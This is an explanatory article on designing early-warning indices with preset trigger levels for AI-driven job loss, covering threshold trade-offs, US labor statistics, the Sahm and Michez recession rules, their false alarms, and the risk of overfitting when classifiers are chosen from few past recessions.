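# Early-warning indices with preset trigger levels for AI-driven job loss

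## What an early-warning index does and what AI job loss would look like in the data

An early-warning index is a number that a statistical agency, central bank or research group recalculates on a regular schedule and compares with a preset level. Crossing that level signals that a harmful event, such as a recession or a banking crisis, has begun or is likely to begin soon. Economists have built such indices for decades, and US law already ties some unemployment benefits to indicators of this kind. The spread of AI has led to proposals for a similar index that would flag job loss caused by AI and trigger aid that a legislature had approved in advance.

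An early-warning system starts from one or more data series, such as the monthly unemployment rate or weekly claims for unemployment benefits. If it uses several, it combines them into a single number, called a composite index. It also needs a threshold, a value set in advance at which the indicator counts as giving a signal. To start an action automatically, the system needs a trigger, a rule that a stated action, such as extra weeks of benefits, begins when the indicator crosses the threshold. It then also needs an off rule, the condition under which the action ends. Many published indices have a threshold but no trigger, and leave it to readers to decide what to do.

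An early-warning index also needs a precise definition of the event it is meant to predict. *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison 2000), a Federal Reserve study of currency crises, begins its account of early-warning systems with such a definition. Edison counted a crisis whenever an index of pressure on a country's currency rose more than 2.5 standard deviations above its average. Earlier researchers had used 3. Even with a cutoff chosen to match their results more closely, Edison found 70 crises in 20 countries where the original study had found 72, and for some countries the dates differed.

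### Hits, misses and false alarms

Once the designers have set the event and the threshold, every month on record falls into one of four cells. The counts below are invented, but their scale follows an example of Edison's with 300 months of data and four crises, where a signal counts as correct if a crisis comes within 24 months. A signal would therefore be correct in 96 of the months and wrong in the other 204. The first number in each cell is for a high threshold, and the number in brackets is for a lower one.

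| | A crisis follows | No crisis follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal** | Hit: 24 (38) | False alarm: 6 (22) |
| **No signal** | Miss: 72 (58) | Correct silence: 198 (182) |

Lowering the threshold turns 14 misses into hits but adds 16 false alarms, so the share of signals followed by a crisis drops from 80% to 63%. Any index that doesn't perfectly separate dangerous months from safe ones has a trade-off like this.

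Edison chose thresholds by minimizing the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the rate of false alarms in months with no crisis ahead divided by the rate of hits in months with one ahead. In the invented example, the ratio is 0.12 for the high threshold and 0.27 for the lower one, so this method favors the high threshold, even though it gives no signal in three quarters of the months before a crisis. Similarly, in Edison's real data, the exchange rate's deviation from its trend had the best ratio of all the indicators but ranked only fifteenth by the share of crises preceded by at least one signal. Another approach is to assign a level of harm to each kind of error and choose the threshold with the lowest expected harm.

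The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, sets two thresholds for its banking-crisis indicators. The BIS's *What do EWIs tell us?* (2018) explains that the red threshold must catch at least two thirds of past crises and the lower, amber one at least 90%. By the BIS's rule of thumb, a crisis follows about half of all breaches, so a breach of the red threshold does not mean a two-thirds chance of a crisis. That record is tolerable for a bank supervisor who responds to a breach by examining the data more closely, but it would be harder to defend for a trigger that pays out money.

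### The main labor-market statistics

Most of the candidate series for an AI index come from two monthly surveys reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). One covers about 60,000 households and counts people as unemployed if they had no job in the survey week, were available for work, and either had actively looked for work in the previous four weeks or expected an employer to recall them from a layoff. The labor force is the employed plus the unemployed. The unemployment rate is the unemployed as a percentage of the labor force, and the labor-force participation rate is the labor force as a percentage of the population aged 16 and over, excluding the armed forces and people in institutions.

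Under these definitions, the unemployment rate can fall without anyone finding work. In October 2026, 7.07 million people were unemployed in a labor force of 170.7 million, a rate of 4.1%. If 200,000 of them had given up looking, the rate would have dropped to 4.0%.

The other survey asks roughly 119,000 businesses and government agencies how many people are on their payrolls. It has a smaller margin of error for monthly changes, but a change in total employment still has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant.

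The vacancy rate is job openings divided by the labor force. It was 4.5% in October, based on the number of openings in ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). The official job openings rate for that month was 4.6%, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics divides by employment plus openings instead. The Bureau defines openings fairly narrowly, leaving out positions open only to internal candidates and those that start more than 30 days ahead.

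### Timing, recession dates and revisions

Economists call an indicator leading if it turns before the event, coincident if it turns at about the same time, and lagging if it turns afterwards. Lead time is the gap between the signal and the start of the event, and it is negative when the signal comes after the start. Measuring lead time requires a date for the event. For US recessions, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization, sets the accepted dates.

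The committee defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. It looks for the months when activity peaked and when it reached its low point, the trough. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* lists six monthly measures, including payroll employment, personal income excluding government transfers, and industrial production, to which the committee gives no fixed weights. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* adds that in recent decades the committee has given the most weight to income and payroll employment. The committee does not use the popular rule of two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, which the 2001 recession did not meet.

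Since 1980, the National Bureau of Economic Research committee that dates US recessions has announced peaks 4 to 12 months after they occurred and troughs 8 to 21 months after. It announced on December 1, 2008 that the 2007–2009 recession had begun in December 2007. Official recession dates are therefore useful for testing an index, but they come too late to trigger aid.

The same series can lead at one turning point and lag at another. Unemployment led the December 2007 peak in economic activity, rising from 4.4% in May to 5.0% by the peak. But it lagged the trough of March 1991, rising for another 15 months. If an off rule ties aid to the unemployment rate, aid can therefore continue long after output starts to recover, which may be what people still looking for work need.

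Jobs data are also published weeks after the period they cover. The October 2026 jobs report covered the week or pay period containing October 12 and came out on November 6. The openings and layoffs figures for October came out on December 1.

Payroll figures are revised after they are first published. The August 2026 issue of *The Employment Situation* put that month's payroll gain at 162,000. The bureau later cut the figure to 133,000 and then raised it to 186,000. September's gain went from 29,000 to 60,000, and then to 3,000 in the release of December 4, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), an automated record of official figures. An index that gave a signal whenever monthly gains fell below 50,000 would have given one for September, withdrawn it a month later and then restored it. A trigger would have to use real-time data, meaning the figures as first published,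 so testing a rule on today's revised figures can make it look better than it would have been in use. An index that needs an unbroken monthly series must also have a provision for missing data, since a government shutdown stopped the household survey for October 2025.

### How AI could reduce work

Displacement means the loss of jobs or job openings because AI does the work. It could happen in several ways, which would show up in different places in the data.

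| Route | Where it would show | How late |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | Weekly benefit claims; layoffs rate; job losers among the unemployed | Claims within days; the layoffs rate about a month after the month ends |
| Slower hiring | Hires rate; payroll growth; long-term unemployment | The hires rate after about a month; the effect on employment builds up over years |
| Fewer entry-level openings | Vacancy rate; new entrants among the unemployed | About a month for openings, but national totals may hide it altogether |
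| Lower pay | Average hourly earnings | Weeks to publish; often a year or more for pay to adjust |
| Shorter hours | Average workweek; people working part time who want full-time jobs | Weeks; possibly before any layoffs |
| Exit from the labor force | Participation rate; discouraged workers | Weeks to publish, but often after months of failed job search |

Layoffs are the easiest form of AI job loss to see, but even they can be hard to notice in the totals. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.6 million people each month, about 1% of their workers, so the AI-attributed layoffs are about 0.3% of the total. The count omits hiring freezes and teams that shrink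 because nobody replaces the people who leave.

Slower hiring is harder to detect. In Goldman's model, the net drag from AI was about 11,000 jobs a month as of June 2026, less than a tenth of the smallest monthly change that the payroll survey can reliably detect. A drag of that size would add up to several hundred thousand jobs over a few years without causing a noticeable change in any single month.

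The official job openings figures are of limited use for tracking entry-level work because they are broken down by industry and region but not by experience. The household survey does count new entrants, people looking for their first job, but the number swings from month to month, rising from 702,000 in August to 818,000 in September and then falling to 778,000 in October. Average hourly earnings can mislead because they can rise while demand for labor falls if firms stop hiring low-paid juniors. The number of people working part time because they couldn't get full-time work fell by 414,000 in August and rose by 339,000 in October, and swings that large could hide a small AI effect.

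One way around the noise is to compare occupations. Researchers give each occupation an AI exposure score based on how much of its work AI could do or already does. The exposure gap is the difference in an outcome, such as employment growth, between high-scoring and low-scoring occupations. A general slump that hit both groups equally would leave the gap unchanged. Private payroll records are detailed enough for such comparisons, including for young workers in exposed jobs.

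Recessions may still make AI job loss hard to identify, because they do not affect all occupations equally. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes work by Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs, who found that the share of Americans in routine jobs held steady in expansions and fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, without recovering afterwards. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Briggs expects AI to follow the same pattern, with up to 9% of workers displaced over the whole transition and slower hiring lowering employment by another 3%. If he is right, an AI index and a recession index would tend to signal at the same time, and the causes would be hardest to distinguish when governments most wanted to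 know them.

### The position at the end of 2026

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.6% a year earlier (*The Employment Situation* for November 2025). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, though forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment fell because the labor force shrank by 178,000, bringing its decline over the year to 1 million (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). People out of work for 27 weeks or more made up 28% of the unemployed. In October the layoffs rate was near its historic low, and openings rose most in finance and professional services, which Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, lists among the fields that seem most vulnerable to AI. None of this looks like large-scale displacement. Slow displacement could explain the weak hiring and long job searches, but so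 could employers' caution over interest rates and inflation, as CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggests.

The November figures also show how a warning threshold can become outdated. The breakeven rate is the number of new jobs needed each month to keep unemployment steady. According to a Dallas Fed paper cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *‘Welcome to the new zero’*, this rate fell from a peak of about 250,000 in 2023 to slightly below zero in late 2025, mainly because immigration had fallen. Other estimates for 2026 range from 20,000 to 50,000. A warning threshold of 100,000 new jobs a month would have been reasonable in 2023 but would have produced repeated false alarms in the year to September 2026, when monthly gains averaged about 48,000.

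### An event with no agreed past instance

Designers of a recession rule can at least test it against past recessions. The NBER committee has dated six since 1980, and its chronology includes many earlier ones. That is still a small number, and *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction* warns that thresholds tuned to past crises tend to fit noise in the sample and often do worse on new events. The usual safeguard is an out-of-sample test, which uses events that weren't used to choose the rule. The BIS pools data from many countries because no single country has had enough banking crises to calibrate on.

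No country has had an episode of AI job displacement that economists agree on, so there are no past events to pool. Economists also have not settled how many jobs, over what period and with what proof of cause, would count as an episode. In the two-by-two table, the column for months with an event ahead is therefore empty. A designer can run a proposed index over the years before capable AI existed and count its false alarms, but cannot count its misses. The earlier waves of automation that Briggs studied are a partial substitute, though they mostly affected routine work and took decades. A designer borrowing from any recession rule or benefit trigger therefore needs to ask how much of its design depended on fitting past events, and how much would still work without them.

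## The Sahm rule: one data series and one threshold

The Sahm rule signals a US recession when unemployment has risen by half a percentage point from its recent low. Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, published it in a chapter of *Recession Ready* (2019), edited by Boushey, Nunn and Shambaugh. The book collects proposals for budget measures that start automatically in a downturn. From the outset, Sahm meant the rule to trigger government payments to households early in a recession, without waiting for Congress to pass a law. In her newsletter post *The Sahm rule*, she insists that "the star was always the stimulus check" and that other people named the indicator after her.

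The rule uses only the monthly unemployment rate:

Reading = average unemployment rate over the latest three months − lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months

A reading of 0.50 percentage points or more counts as a signal. Averaging over three months smooths out some of the random movement in the household survey.

### The payment plan

Under Sahm's plan, a signal would trigger a lump-sum payment to every adult, plus half that amount for each dependent child. The payments would total 0.7% of GDP in the first year. Growth in consumer spending has slowed by about 2 percentage points in a typical recession since the mid-1970s, and the payments would offset about half of that slowdown. Sahm chose lump sums because studies of earlier stimulus programs found that people spend one large payment sooner than the same money spread over a year of paychecks.

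Whether a second payment follows depends on how far unemployment has risen since the first signal. If it has gone up by 2 points or more within a year, households get the same total again. After the second year, and once unemployment has passed its peak, the payments shrink according to a formula:

Share of the full amount = (current rate − starting rate − 2) ÷ (peak rate − starting rate − 2)

If unemployment starts at 5%, peaks at 10% and is now 9%, the share is 2/3. The same formula gives the off rule, which ends payments once unemployment is within 2 points of its starting rate.

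Sahm tested the plan on the 2007–2009 recession. In April 2008 the three-month average reached 5.0%, half a point above its low of a year earlier, which would have triggered about $100 billion in payments, or roughly $500 for a single adult. A year later the average was 8.5%, which would have triggered a second $100 billion. The tax credit that Congress passed for that period was worth about half as much. The last of the broad support for households expired in early 2013, when unemployment was still 2.7 points above its pre-recession level. Under Sahm's formula, households would still have been receiving a reduced amount.

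Of the recessions since 1970 that Sahm examined, only those of 1973–75, 1981–82 and 2008–9 would have met the condition for a second year. Unemployment eventually rose by 2 points in the others too, but too slowly to qualify. Sahm left those cases to unemployment insurance, food assistance and any other measures Congress chose to add.

She also allowed for a weaker version in which the signal would only start a vote in Congress. Bills in Congress used the rule as their trigger, but none had become law when the pandemic began.

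### Why the rule measures a change, and where 0.5 came from

The normal unemployment rate drifts over time, which makes a fixed threshold such as 6% unreliable, though simpler. Sahm cites Congressional Budget Office estimates that put the normal rate at 6.2% in 1978 and 4.6% in 2019. Around 1978, unemployment would have stayed above a 6% threshold for long stretches without a recession, and around 2019 the same threshold would have given a very late warning. Sahm added in November 2026, in remarks quoted in Econbrowser's *Sahm Rule* (2026), that countries enter recessions from both high and low unemployment, and that even a modest rise "can start to snowball".

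Others used the same idea before Sahm. *Claudia Sahm's Recession Denial Theory Flunks a Simple Data Test* (MishTalk) says that Edward McKelvey, a senior economist at Goldman Sachs, used an identical calculation with a threshold of 0.30, and it faults Sahm for not crediting him. *Reading the Tea Leaves of the U.S. Business Cycle* (Liberty Street Economics, New York Fed, 2020) lists several other users of a threshold near 0.3, including Ben Bernanke in 2006. It also lists a formal version with a threshold of 0.35, which Jan Hatzius and Sven Jari Stehn published in 2012.

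Sahm changed the threshold. A lower one gives an earlier signal but also false alarms. Menzie Chinn, on the blog Econbrowser, ran the 0.3 version on real-time data and found three. Sahm picked 0.50 because, in real-time data from 1970 on, rises of that size had occurred only during recessions or shortly after them. The signal came on average within three months of a recession's start, and never more than four months after it. For the recession that began in December 2007, it would have come with the April 2008 figures, about seven months before the NBER committee's announcement. Sahm acknowledged that the rule gives almost no advance warning and that the size of the early rise is a poor guide to how bad the recession will be.

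The rule's full postwar record is slightly less accurate, and sources count its errors differently. Sahm reports one false alarm, in 1959, six months before a recession. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) lists early signals in December 1959 and October 1969, and a signal in November 1976 with no recession during or after it.

Half a point works as a threshold because US unemployment rarely rises a little and then stops. In The Money Illusion's *Sahm's Rule and mini-recessions*, Scott Sumner describes finding 12 occasions since 1948 when unemployment rose more than 0.6 points from a low during an expansion. Eleven ended in recessions, and the exception was the 1959 steel strike. Unemployment rose by at least 2.2 points in each of those recessions. Sumner notes that other countries do have small recessions, and that the rule works less well there. Australia's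 central bank prefers a threshold of 0.75 points.

The New York Fed economists offer some theoretical support for the 0.5-point threshold. Under Okun's law, a rough statistical relationship, GDP growth equals a constant *k* minus *c* times the change in unemployment. Output therefore shrinks only when unemployment rises by more than *k*/*c*, which they estimate at about 0.5 points. This supports the threshold as a recession rule but raises a problem for an AI index. If AI raised productivity, *k* would go up, and unemployment could climb by well over half a point while output kept growing. The threshold is also safe because of the gap that Sumner found, and there is no record of AI displacement to show whether such job losses keep growing once they begin.

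### The false alarm of 2024

The July 2024 jobs report put unemployment at 4.3%, after 4.1% in June and 4.0% in May. The three-month average was 4.13%. The lowest average of the previous year, for May to July 2023, was 3.60%. The difference was 0.53 percentage points, up from 0.43 a month earlier, so the rule gave its first signal since the pandemic.

The margin was smaller than the rounding in the data, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the unemployment rate to one decimal place. *Thinking About the Sahm Rule* (TBPInvictus, 2024) uses the number of unemployed to calculate that June's 4.1% was 4.05% before rounding and July's 4.3% was 4.25%. According to Wikipedia's article *Sahm rule*, Mike Shedlock of MishTalk redid the calculation with unrounded rates and got 0.49, which would have meant no signal in July.

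The trigger would have come a month later anyway. Employ America (2024), a research group, gives an August reading of 0.57 using the published rates, and an unrounded August rate of 4.22%. Using unrounded rates for the latest three-month average, while leaving the earlier low as published, lowers the reading to about 0.54. The difference between 0.49 and 0.53 is trivial for a forecaster, but under a law that used the rule as a trigger, it would have determined whether roughly $200 billion (0.7% of US GDP at the time) went out a month earlier or later. Such a law therefore has to specify how to round.

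No recession followed. GDP had grown at an annual rate of 2.8% in the second quarter, employers were still adding jobs, and unemployment was 4.2% in November 2024, slightly below its July rate. Under Sahm's plan, households would have received one round of payments anyway, but not a second, which would have required unemployment above 6%. The strict condition for the second year also limits the cost of a false alarm. The magazine Reason was still relieved that Congress had never adopted the plan, because the federal deficit was heading for $2 trillion that year.

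Sahm said at once that she did not think the economy was in recession. She attributed the signal to a growing labor supply. Unemployment rises when people lose jobs, but also when more people start looking for them, and the rule treats both alike. Daniel (2024) reported in *This recession indicator is flashing red* that immigration had been high and that 420,000 people had joined the labor force in July alone. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo agreed, telling Fortune (2024) that the rule "was designed for a decline in labor demand".

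Sahm had raised this problem before the signal came, as *Wall Street is worrying about the 'Sahm Rule'* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that July, so she did not invent it afterwards to excuse the rule. She had also warned in 2022 that the rule might fail the following year for a different reason. Households had unusually large savings, which could keep spending up even if some people lost their jobs.

Her critics had two good answers. Shedlock pointed out that in 7 of 10 earlier recessions the labor force was larger in the third month than at the start, so a growing labor force can't by itself show that a signal is false. The Congressional Research Service found that almost two thirds of the increase in unemployment over the year came from people who had lost jobs, and only about a third from people entering or re-entering the labor force.

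Both sides can be right, because demand for workers was weakening and the extra supply was enough to push the reading over the threshold. If a third of the rise came from entrants, the reading without them would have been about 0.35. Using a different method, the consultancy RSM similarly estimated that August's unemployment rate would have been 4.0% instead of 4.2% without the growth in labor supply. The arithmetic is rough, since entrants also take longer to find work when employers are hiring less. Shedlock had put the odds of a recession at well over 50%.

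An AI index would face a harder version of the same problem. In 2024 economists had to separate the effects of labor supply from those of labor demand. To identify AI's effect, they would also have to separate it from every other cause of weak labor demand, and the unemployment rate alone doesn't distinguish between those causes.

### A slow rise

The rule compares unemployment only with its low of the past 12 months. If AI displaces workers gradually and the unemployment rate rises by 0.04 percentage points every month, the three-month average also rises by 0.04 a month, and its lowest value in the comparison period is always the one from 12 months earlier. The reading then stays at 12 × 0.04 = 0.48. After five years, the unemployment rate is up by 2.4 points, or about 4.1 million people in today's labor force, and the rule has never been triggered.

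| Monthly rise (points) | Reading once it settles | Signal | Total rise after five years (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.24 | None | 1.2 |
| 0.03 | 0.36 | None | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.48 | None | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | In month 11 | 3.0 |

If the same 2.4 points came within a single year, the signal would arrive in the fourth month.

These figures assume unrounded data with no noise. With rates rounded to one decimal, the 0.04 path would produce a reading of exactly 0.50 in two months out of every five, so the rule would switch on and off repeatedly. At 0.03 a month, rounding makes no difference, and the reading never exceeds 0.40. To reach 0.5 without rounding, the unemployment rate has to rise by 0.5 ÷ 12, or about 0.042 points, every month for a year. That is about 71,000 more unemployed people each month, all still looking for work. Goldman Sachs's estimate of the net drag from AI in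 mid-2026 was 11,000 jobs a month. If each of those jobs meant one more unemployed person, they would add less than 0.08 to the reading.

Even if unemployment rose by 0.05 percentage points a month, fast enough for the rule to give a signal, Sahm's payment plan would not suit workers facing a permanent loss of demand for their skills. They would get only one payment, because unemployment would rise by 0.6 points over the following year and a second payment requires a rise of 2 points.

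Something close to the slow path has already happened, whatever its cause. Unemployment rose from 3.4% in April 2023 to 4.6% in November 2025, an average of 0.039 points a month. The rise was uneven, and its faster first part set off the 2024 signal. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the rule was close to a signal again but had not given one, although unemployment was 1.2 points above its 2023 low. On November 13, 2026, the reading was 0.00, according to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026), because unemployment of 4.1% matched the lowest rate of the past year. Unemployment was still 0.7 points higher than in April 2023, but the rule compares it only with rates from the past year.

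A longer comparison period would help. Measured against the low of the previous three years, the 0.04 path gives a reading of 1.44. But a three-year rule would need a new threshold, because it would also have registered most of the rise between 2023 and 2025, when there was no recession. Whether that counts as a false alarm depends on whether the index is meant to detect recessions or gradual displacement.

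### Workers who leave, and jobs that never open

The rule also misses people who stop looking for work. Suppose that unemployment starts at its October 2026 rate, 4.14% before rounding, and that AI eliminates another million jobs over a year while nothing else changes:

| What the million workers do | Unemployment rate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All look for new jobs | 4.73% | +0.59 |
| Half look, half leave the labor force | 4.45% | +0.31 |
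| All leave the labor force | 4.17% | +0.02 |

The reading crosses the threshold only in the first case, and only narrowly. Sahm considered this problem in 2019 and judged that the change in unemployment had still been a remarkably reliable signal, at least at the start of recessions. That finding is about sudden downturns, so it is less reassuring about older workers who retire early after their occupation shrinks, or about a month like November 2026, when unemployment fell even though employers cut jobs.

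One alternative is the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, which falls whether or not those out of work are searching. Employ America tested a version of the rule on this series and found that it crossed the half-point threshold before the recessions of 2001 and 2008 began. The share was still at its peak of 80.9% in August 2024, so this version would also have avoided that year's false alarm. It did badly in earlier recessions, probably because women's growing employment hid the losses. Long-term trends in who works can therefore distort this measure too. Employ America also doubts that 11 postwar recessions are enough to establish any statistical rule.

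Employers may also stop hiring while laying off almost nobody, so that graduates and others without a job search for longer. Unemployment may then rise only slowly, or not at all if would-be entrants stay in education or give up looking. In January 2026, when the Sahm rule reading was 0.35, Sahm described the US labor market in much these terms in Pringle (2026), *I just don't have a good feeling about this*. She worried about people who hear that there are no layoffs and conclude that all is well, when a very low hiring rate "has real implications for workers coming into the labor market". She thought the cause might be structural shifts, which can be slow and hard to assess as they happen, and warned policymakers against relying too heavily on her own rule. In her view, AI did not explain the weak hiring at that point.

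She also doubted that the usual response to a recession would help, because consumers and businesses were still spending and more demand would not fix whatever was holding back hiring. Her objection applies to the checks in her 2019 plan as well as to the threshold. The plan pays every adult because a recession cuts spending across the economy, whereas a hiring freeze in a few occupations hurts a much smaller group for longer.

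A few months later, when unemployment was steady at 4.3%, Goldman Sachs's composite index of labor market slack showed more weakness than the unemployment rate did, according to the Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs says the jobs market is weaker than unemployment data suggests*. The Michez rule adds the vacancy rate because a drop in hiring plans should appear in job openings before it appears in unemployment.

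## The Michez rule and Michaillat's tests: choosing a threshold from few recessions

The Michez rule signals a US recession when unemployment has risen and job vacancies have fallen, both by at least 0.3 percentage points. Michaillat and Saez (2024), in *Has the Recession Started?*, proposed it in the weeks when the Sahm rule was giving its false alarm. The rule takes three steps:

Rise in unemployment = the Sahm rule's reading, except that it cannot fall below zero

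Fall in vacancies = highest three-month average vacancy rate over the past 12 months − its latest value

Reading = the smaller of the two

If unemployment has risen by 0.6 points and vacancies have fallen by 0.2, the reading is 0.2 and there is no signal.

Taking the smaller number removes noise, because false movements in the two series seldom coincide. In June 2003, the rise in unemployment reached 0.5 points without a recession, which is why Sahm's threshold could not be lower. Vacancies had fallen much less, so the combined reading reached only 0.28. In July 1967, vacancies gave the misleading signal, and the combined reading again stayed below 0.3.

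The Michez rule's lower threshold more than makes up for the delay from using the smaller of two numbers. Across the nine recessions from 1960 to 2022, the rule signaled a recession an average of 0.8 months after it started, compared with 2.1 months for the Sahm rule. It was earlier in seven and tied in 2020. In 2008 it was two months later, because employers took some time to cut job openings.

Both averages make detection look slightly earlier than it would have been in real time. Michaillat and Saez date a signal to the previous month if that month's reading was closer to the threshold, and each month's data come out only in the following month. Econbrowser (2024) pointed out that the first version of the paper also appeared to use revised data.

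An AI index that requires both movements could miss some of AI's effects on jobs. A general drop in demand for workers raises unemployment and lowers vacancies. But if AI eliminated jobs in some occupations while employers elsewhere struggled to fill openings, unemployment and vacancies could rise together, and the rule would not trigger. It also would not trigger in a hiring freeze that cut vacancies but left unemployment flat. The lower threshold does help detect gradual displacement. The unemployment rate has to rise by only 0.025 percentage points a month for a year, or about 43,000 people a month in today's labor force, compared with 71,000 for the Sahm rule. The vacancy rate would have to fall at least as fast.

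### A second threshold and a probability

The 0.3 threshold is the lowest that gives no false alarms between 1960 and 2022. Michaillat and Saez also looked for the highest threshold that gives no misses, which is 0.8, because the reading peaked at 0.81 in the recession of 1960. They treat a recession as certain above 0.8. Between the two thresholds, they calculate a probability:

Probability = (reading − 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.3)

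In August 2024 the reading was 0.54, so the probability of a recession was 0.24 ÷ 0.5 = 48%.

The formula assumes that there is one true threshold between 0.3 and 0.8 and that every value in that range is equally likely. Michaillat and Saez call the resulting probability "a byproduct of our ignorance". It doesn't mean that about half of all such readings in the past led to recessions.

A single old recession can greatly change the recession probability that the Michez rule gives. With the data extended back to 1929, the rule still caught every recession without a false alarm, but the 1937 recession forced the upper threshold down to 0.6. That raised the probability for August 2024 to 80%. A law that paid aid in proportion to this probability would have paid two thirds more as a result.

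The vacancy data did not prevent the false alarm of 2024. The Michez rule crossed its threshold that spring, before the Sahm rule did. By June 2025 the reading was still above the lower threshold but had dropped so far that the probability of a recession was low, according to Econbrowser's *Michaillat-Saez Recession Indicator* (2025).

### Two million perfect records

Michaillat (2025) then had a computer search for better ways to combine the same two series. *Recession Detection Along the Anticipation-Precision Frontier* reports more than two million classifiers, each an indicator paired with a threshold, that detected all 15 recessions from 1929 to 2021 without a false alarm. He kept seven whose signals came early and at a consistent interval from the start of a recession. In May 2025, five of the seven were signaling a recession, so he calculated a 71% probability that the US was in one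 and called the result "an unambiguous signal".

The recession call appears to have been wrong, since the NBER committee has dated no recession since 2020. There was already a sign of trouble in the checks reported in *Early and Accurate Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier* (Michaillat 2025). When classifiers were chosen on shorter stretches of history, the recession probability for May 2025 was 58% with data up to 2004, 83% with data up to 1984 and 25% with data up to 1964.

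Searching through hundreds of millions of rules creates a problem of overfitting. Many rules will match 15 past events partly by luck, and we can't tell them apart from rules that will keep working by a perfect record alone. Michaillat had said beforehand that a false alarm would mean recessions are harder to detect from labor-market data than he had thought.

### Choosing by performance on later events

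Michaillat (2026) revised the method in October 2026 in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*. The new version still starts with a large search. It uses 22 ways of smoothing the data, 18 comparison periods and 11 scales ranging from percentage-point changes to percentage changes, which makes 4,356 versions of each series. Combining unemployment with vacancies in 22 ways gives 95,832 indicators in total.

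The computer tries 10,000 thresholds for each indicator. It keeps an indicator only if some range of thresholds yields one suitably timed signal for each of the 15 recessions between 1929 and 2025, and no other signals. Only 1,028 indicators pass. The bottom of the range sets the early warning, when the recession probability first rises above zero, and the top sets the final warning, when it reaches 100%.

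None of the 4,356 indicators that use unemployment alone passes. Even the original Michez indicator fails, because Michaillat now requires an indicator to return to zero before a new recession can count, and this one stayed above zero between the recessions of 1980 and 1981–82.

The main change is in how he chooses among the surviving classifiers. He compares 34 selection methods, which differ in how many classifiers they average and in whether they favor the earliest early warnings, the earliest final warnings, the most regular timing or the widest gap between thresholds. To test them, he cuts off the data at, say, December 1972, applies each method to the classifiers with a perfect record up to then, and scores the selection on the next episode. Lower scores are better. A month with a 70% recession probability adds 0.3 to the score if there is a recession and 0.7 if there isn't.

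Michaillat then simulated how the procedure would have performed since 1978, when the NBER set up its dating committee. At each stage, the procedure could use only the tests already completed. The table counts months from the start of each recession, which is the month after the peak.

| Recession began | Early warning | Final warning | NBER announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1980 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
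| August 1981 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| August 1990 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| April 2001 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| January 2008 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| March 2020 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Average** | **1.2** | **4.8** | **6.3** |

The procedure detected all six recessions. The 2008 result is the most impressive, since a yield-curve model that Michaillat cites put the probability of recession at 0.1% that August. But the final warnings came only 1.5 months ahead of the committee on average, and even that overstates the lead, because the warnings are dated by the month the data describe, not the month of publication. The June 1980 warning, counted as a tie, would in practice have come after the committee.

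Nobody could have run the procedure in 1978, either, because the vacancy series for 1951 to 2000 was reconstructed later from newspaper advertisements and scaled to match the official survey that began around 2001. Michaillat also acknowledges that he had seen the whole history before he designed the tests.

### The false alarm of 2023–2024

From 1995 onward, the procedure kept selecting the same classifier. That classifier detected the recessions of 2001, 2008 and 2020, then gave an early warning in October 2023 and a final warning in July 2024. By then the method had a perfect in-sample record and a good out-of-sample one, but its recession probability still reached 100% and no recession followed.

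Michaillat attributes this to the labor market cooling from an unusually hot state. The number of openings per unemployed person fell from about two in 2022 to about one in 2024, a level he considers full employment. The classifier measures changes from a recent high or low, so it could not distinguish a return to normal from a fall below it. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (Sikand and Zhang, 2026) applies Michaillat's 2025 method to GDP figures as first published and finds a recession probability close to zero throughout 2022–2025. The GDP-based signals come later, about three months after a recession starts.

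Of the 1,974 classifiers with no errors up to 1984, 1,917 still had none in 2014, so the historical record seemed stable. About a fifth of those then made their first error during the pandemic, and a third of the rest did so during the slowdown, including the classifier in use since 1995.

Its replacement resembles the Michez rule, with thresholds of 0.47 and 0.53. Before the slowdown, this classifier's lower threshold would have been 0.35. Its reading peaked at 0.47 during the slowdown, so Michaillat's procedure raised the threshold to 0.47. The classifier therefore gives a 0% recession probability for 2024, but only because the procedure set the threshold with 2024 already labeled as not a recession. It also gives 0% for August 2026, which is a real prediction because the procedure did not use that month's outcome.

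The new thresholds are only 0.06 points apart, or about 100,000 unemployed people. In the past, the recession probability has taken at most two months to rise from 0 to 100%. The range is narrow only because one non-recession came close to the mildest recession on record, which makes the classifier look more decisive than it is. A slightly worse slowdown that did not become a recession would leave it with no workable threshold.

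The slowdown also changed the ranking of the selection methods. The seven that choose classifiers only for their early warnings ranked lowest. The worst, which picks the single earliest classifier, has an average score of 7.94, compared with 3.71 for the best, which picks the classifier with the earliest final warnings. A classifier that gave very early warnings in the past tends to have a low threshold, just above the highest reading that past expansions happened to produce, so a slightly larger fluctuation is enough to cause a false alarm.

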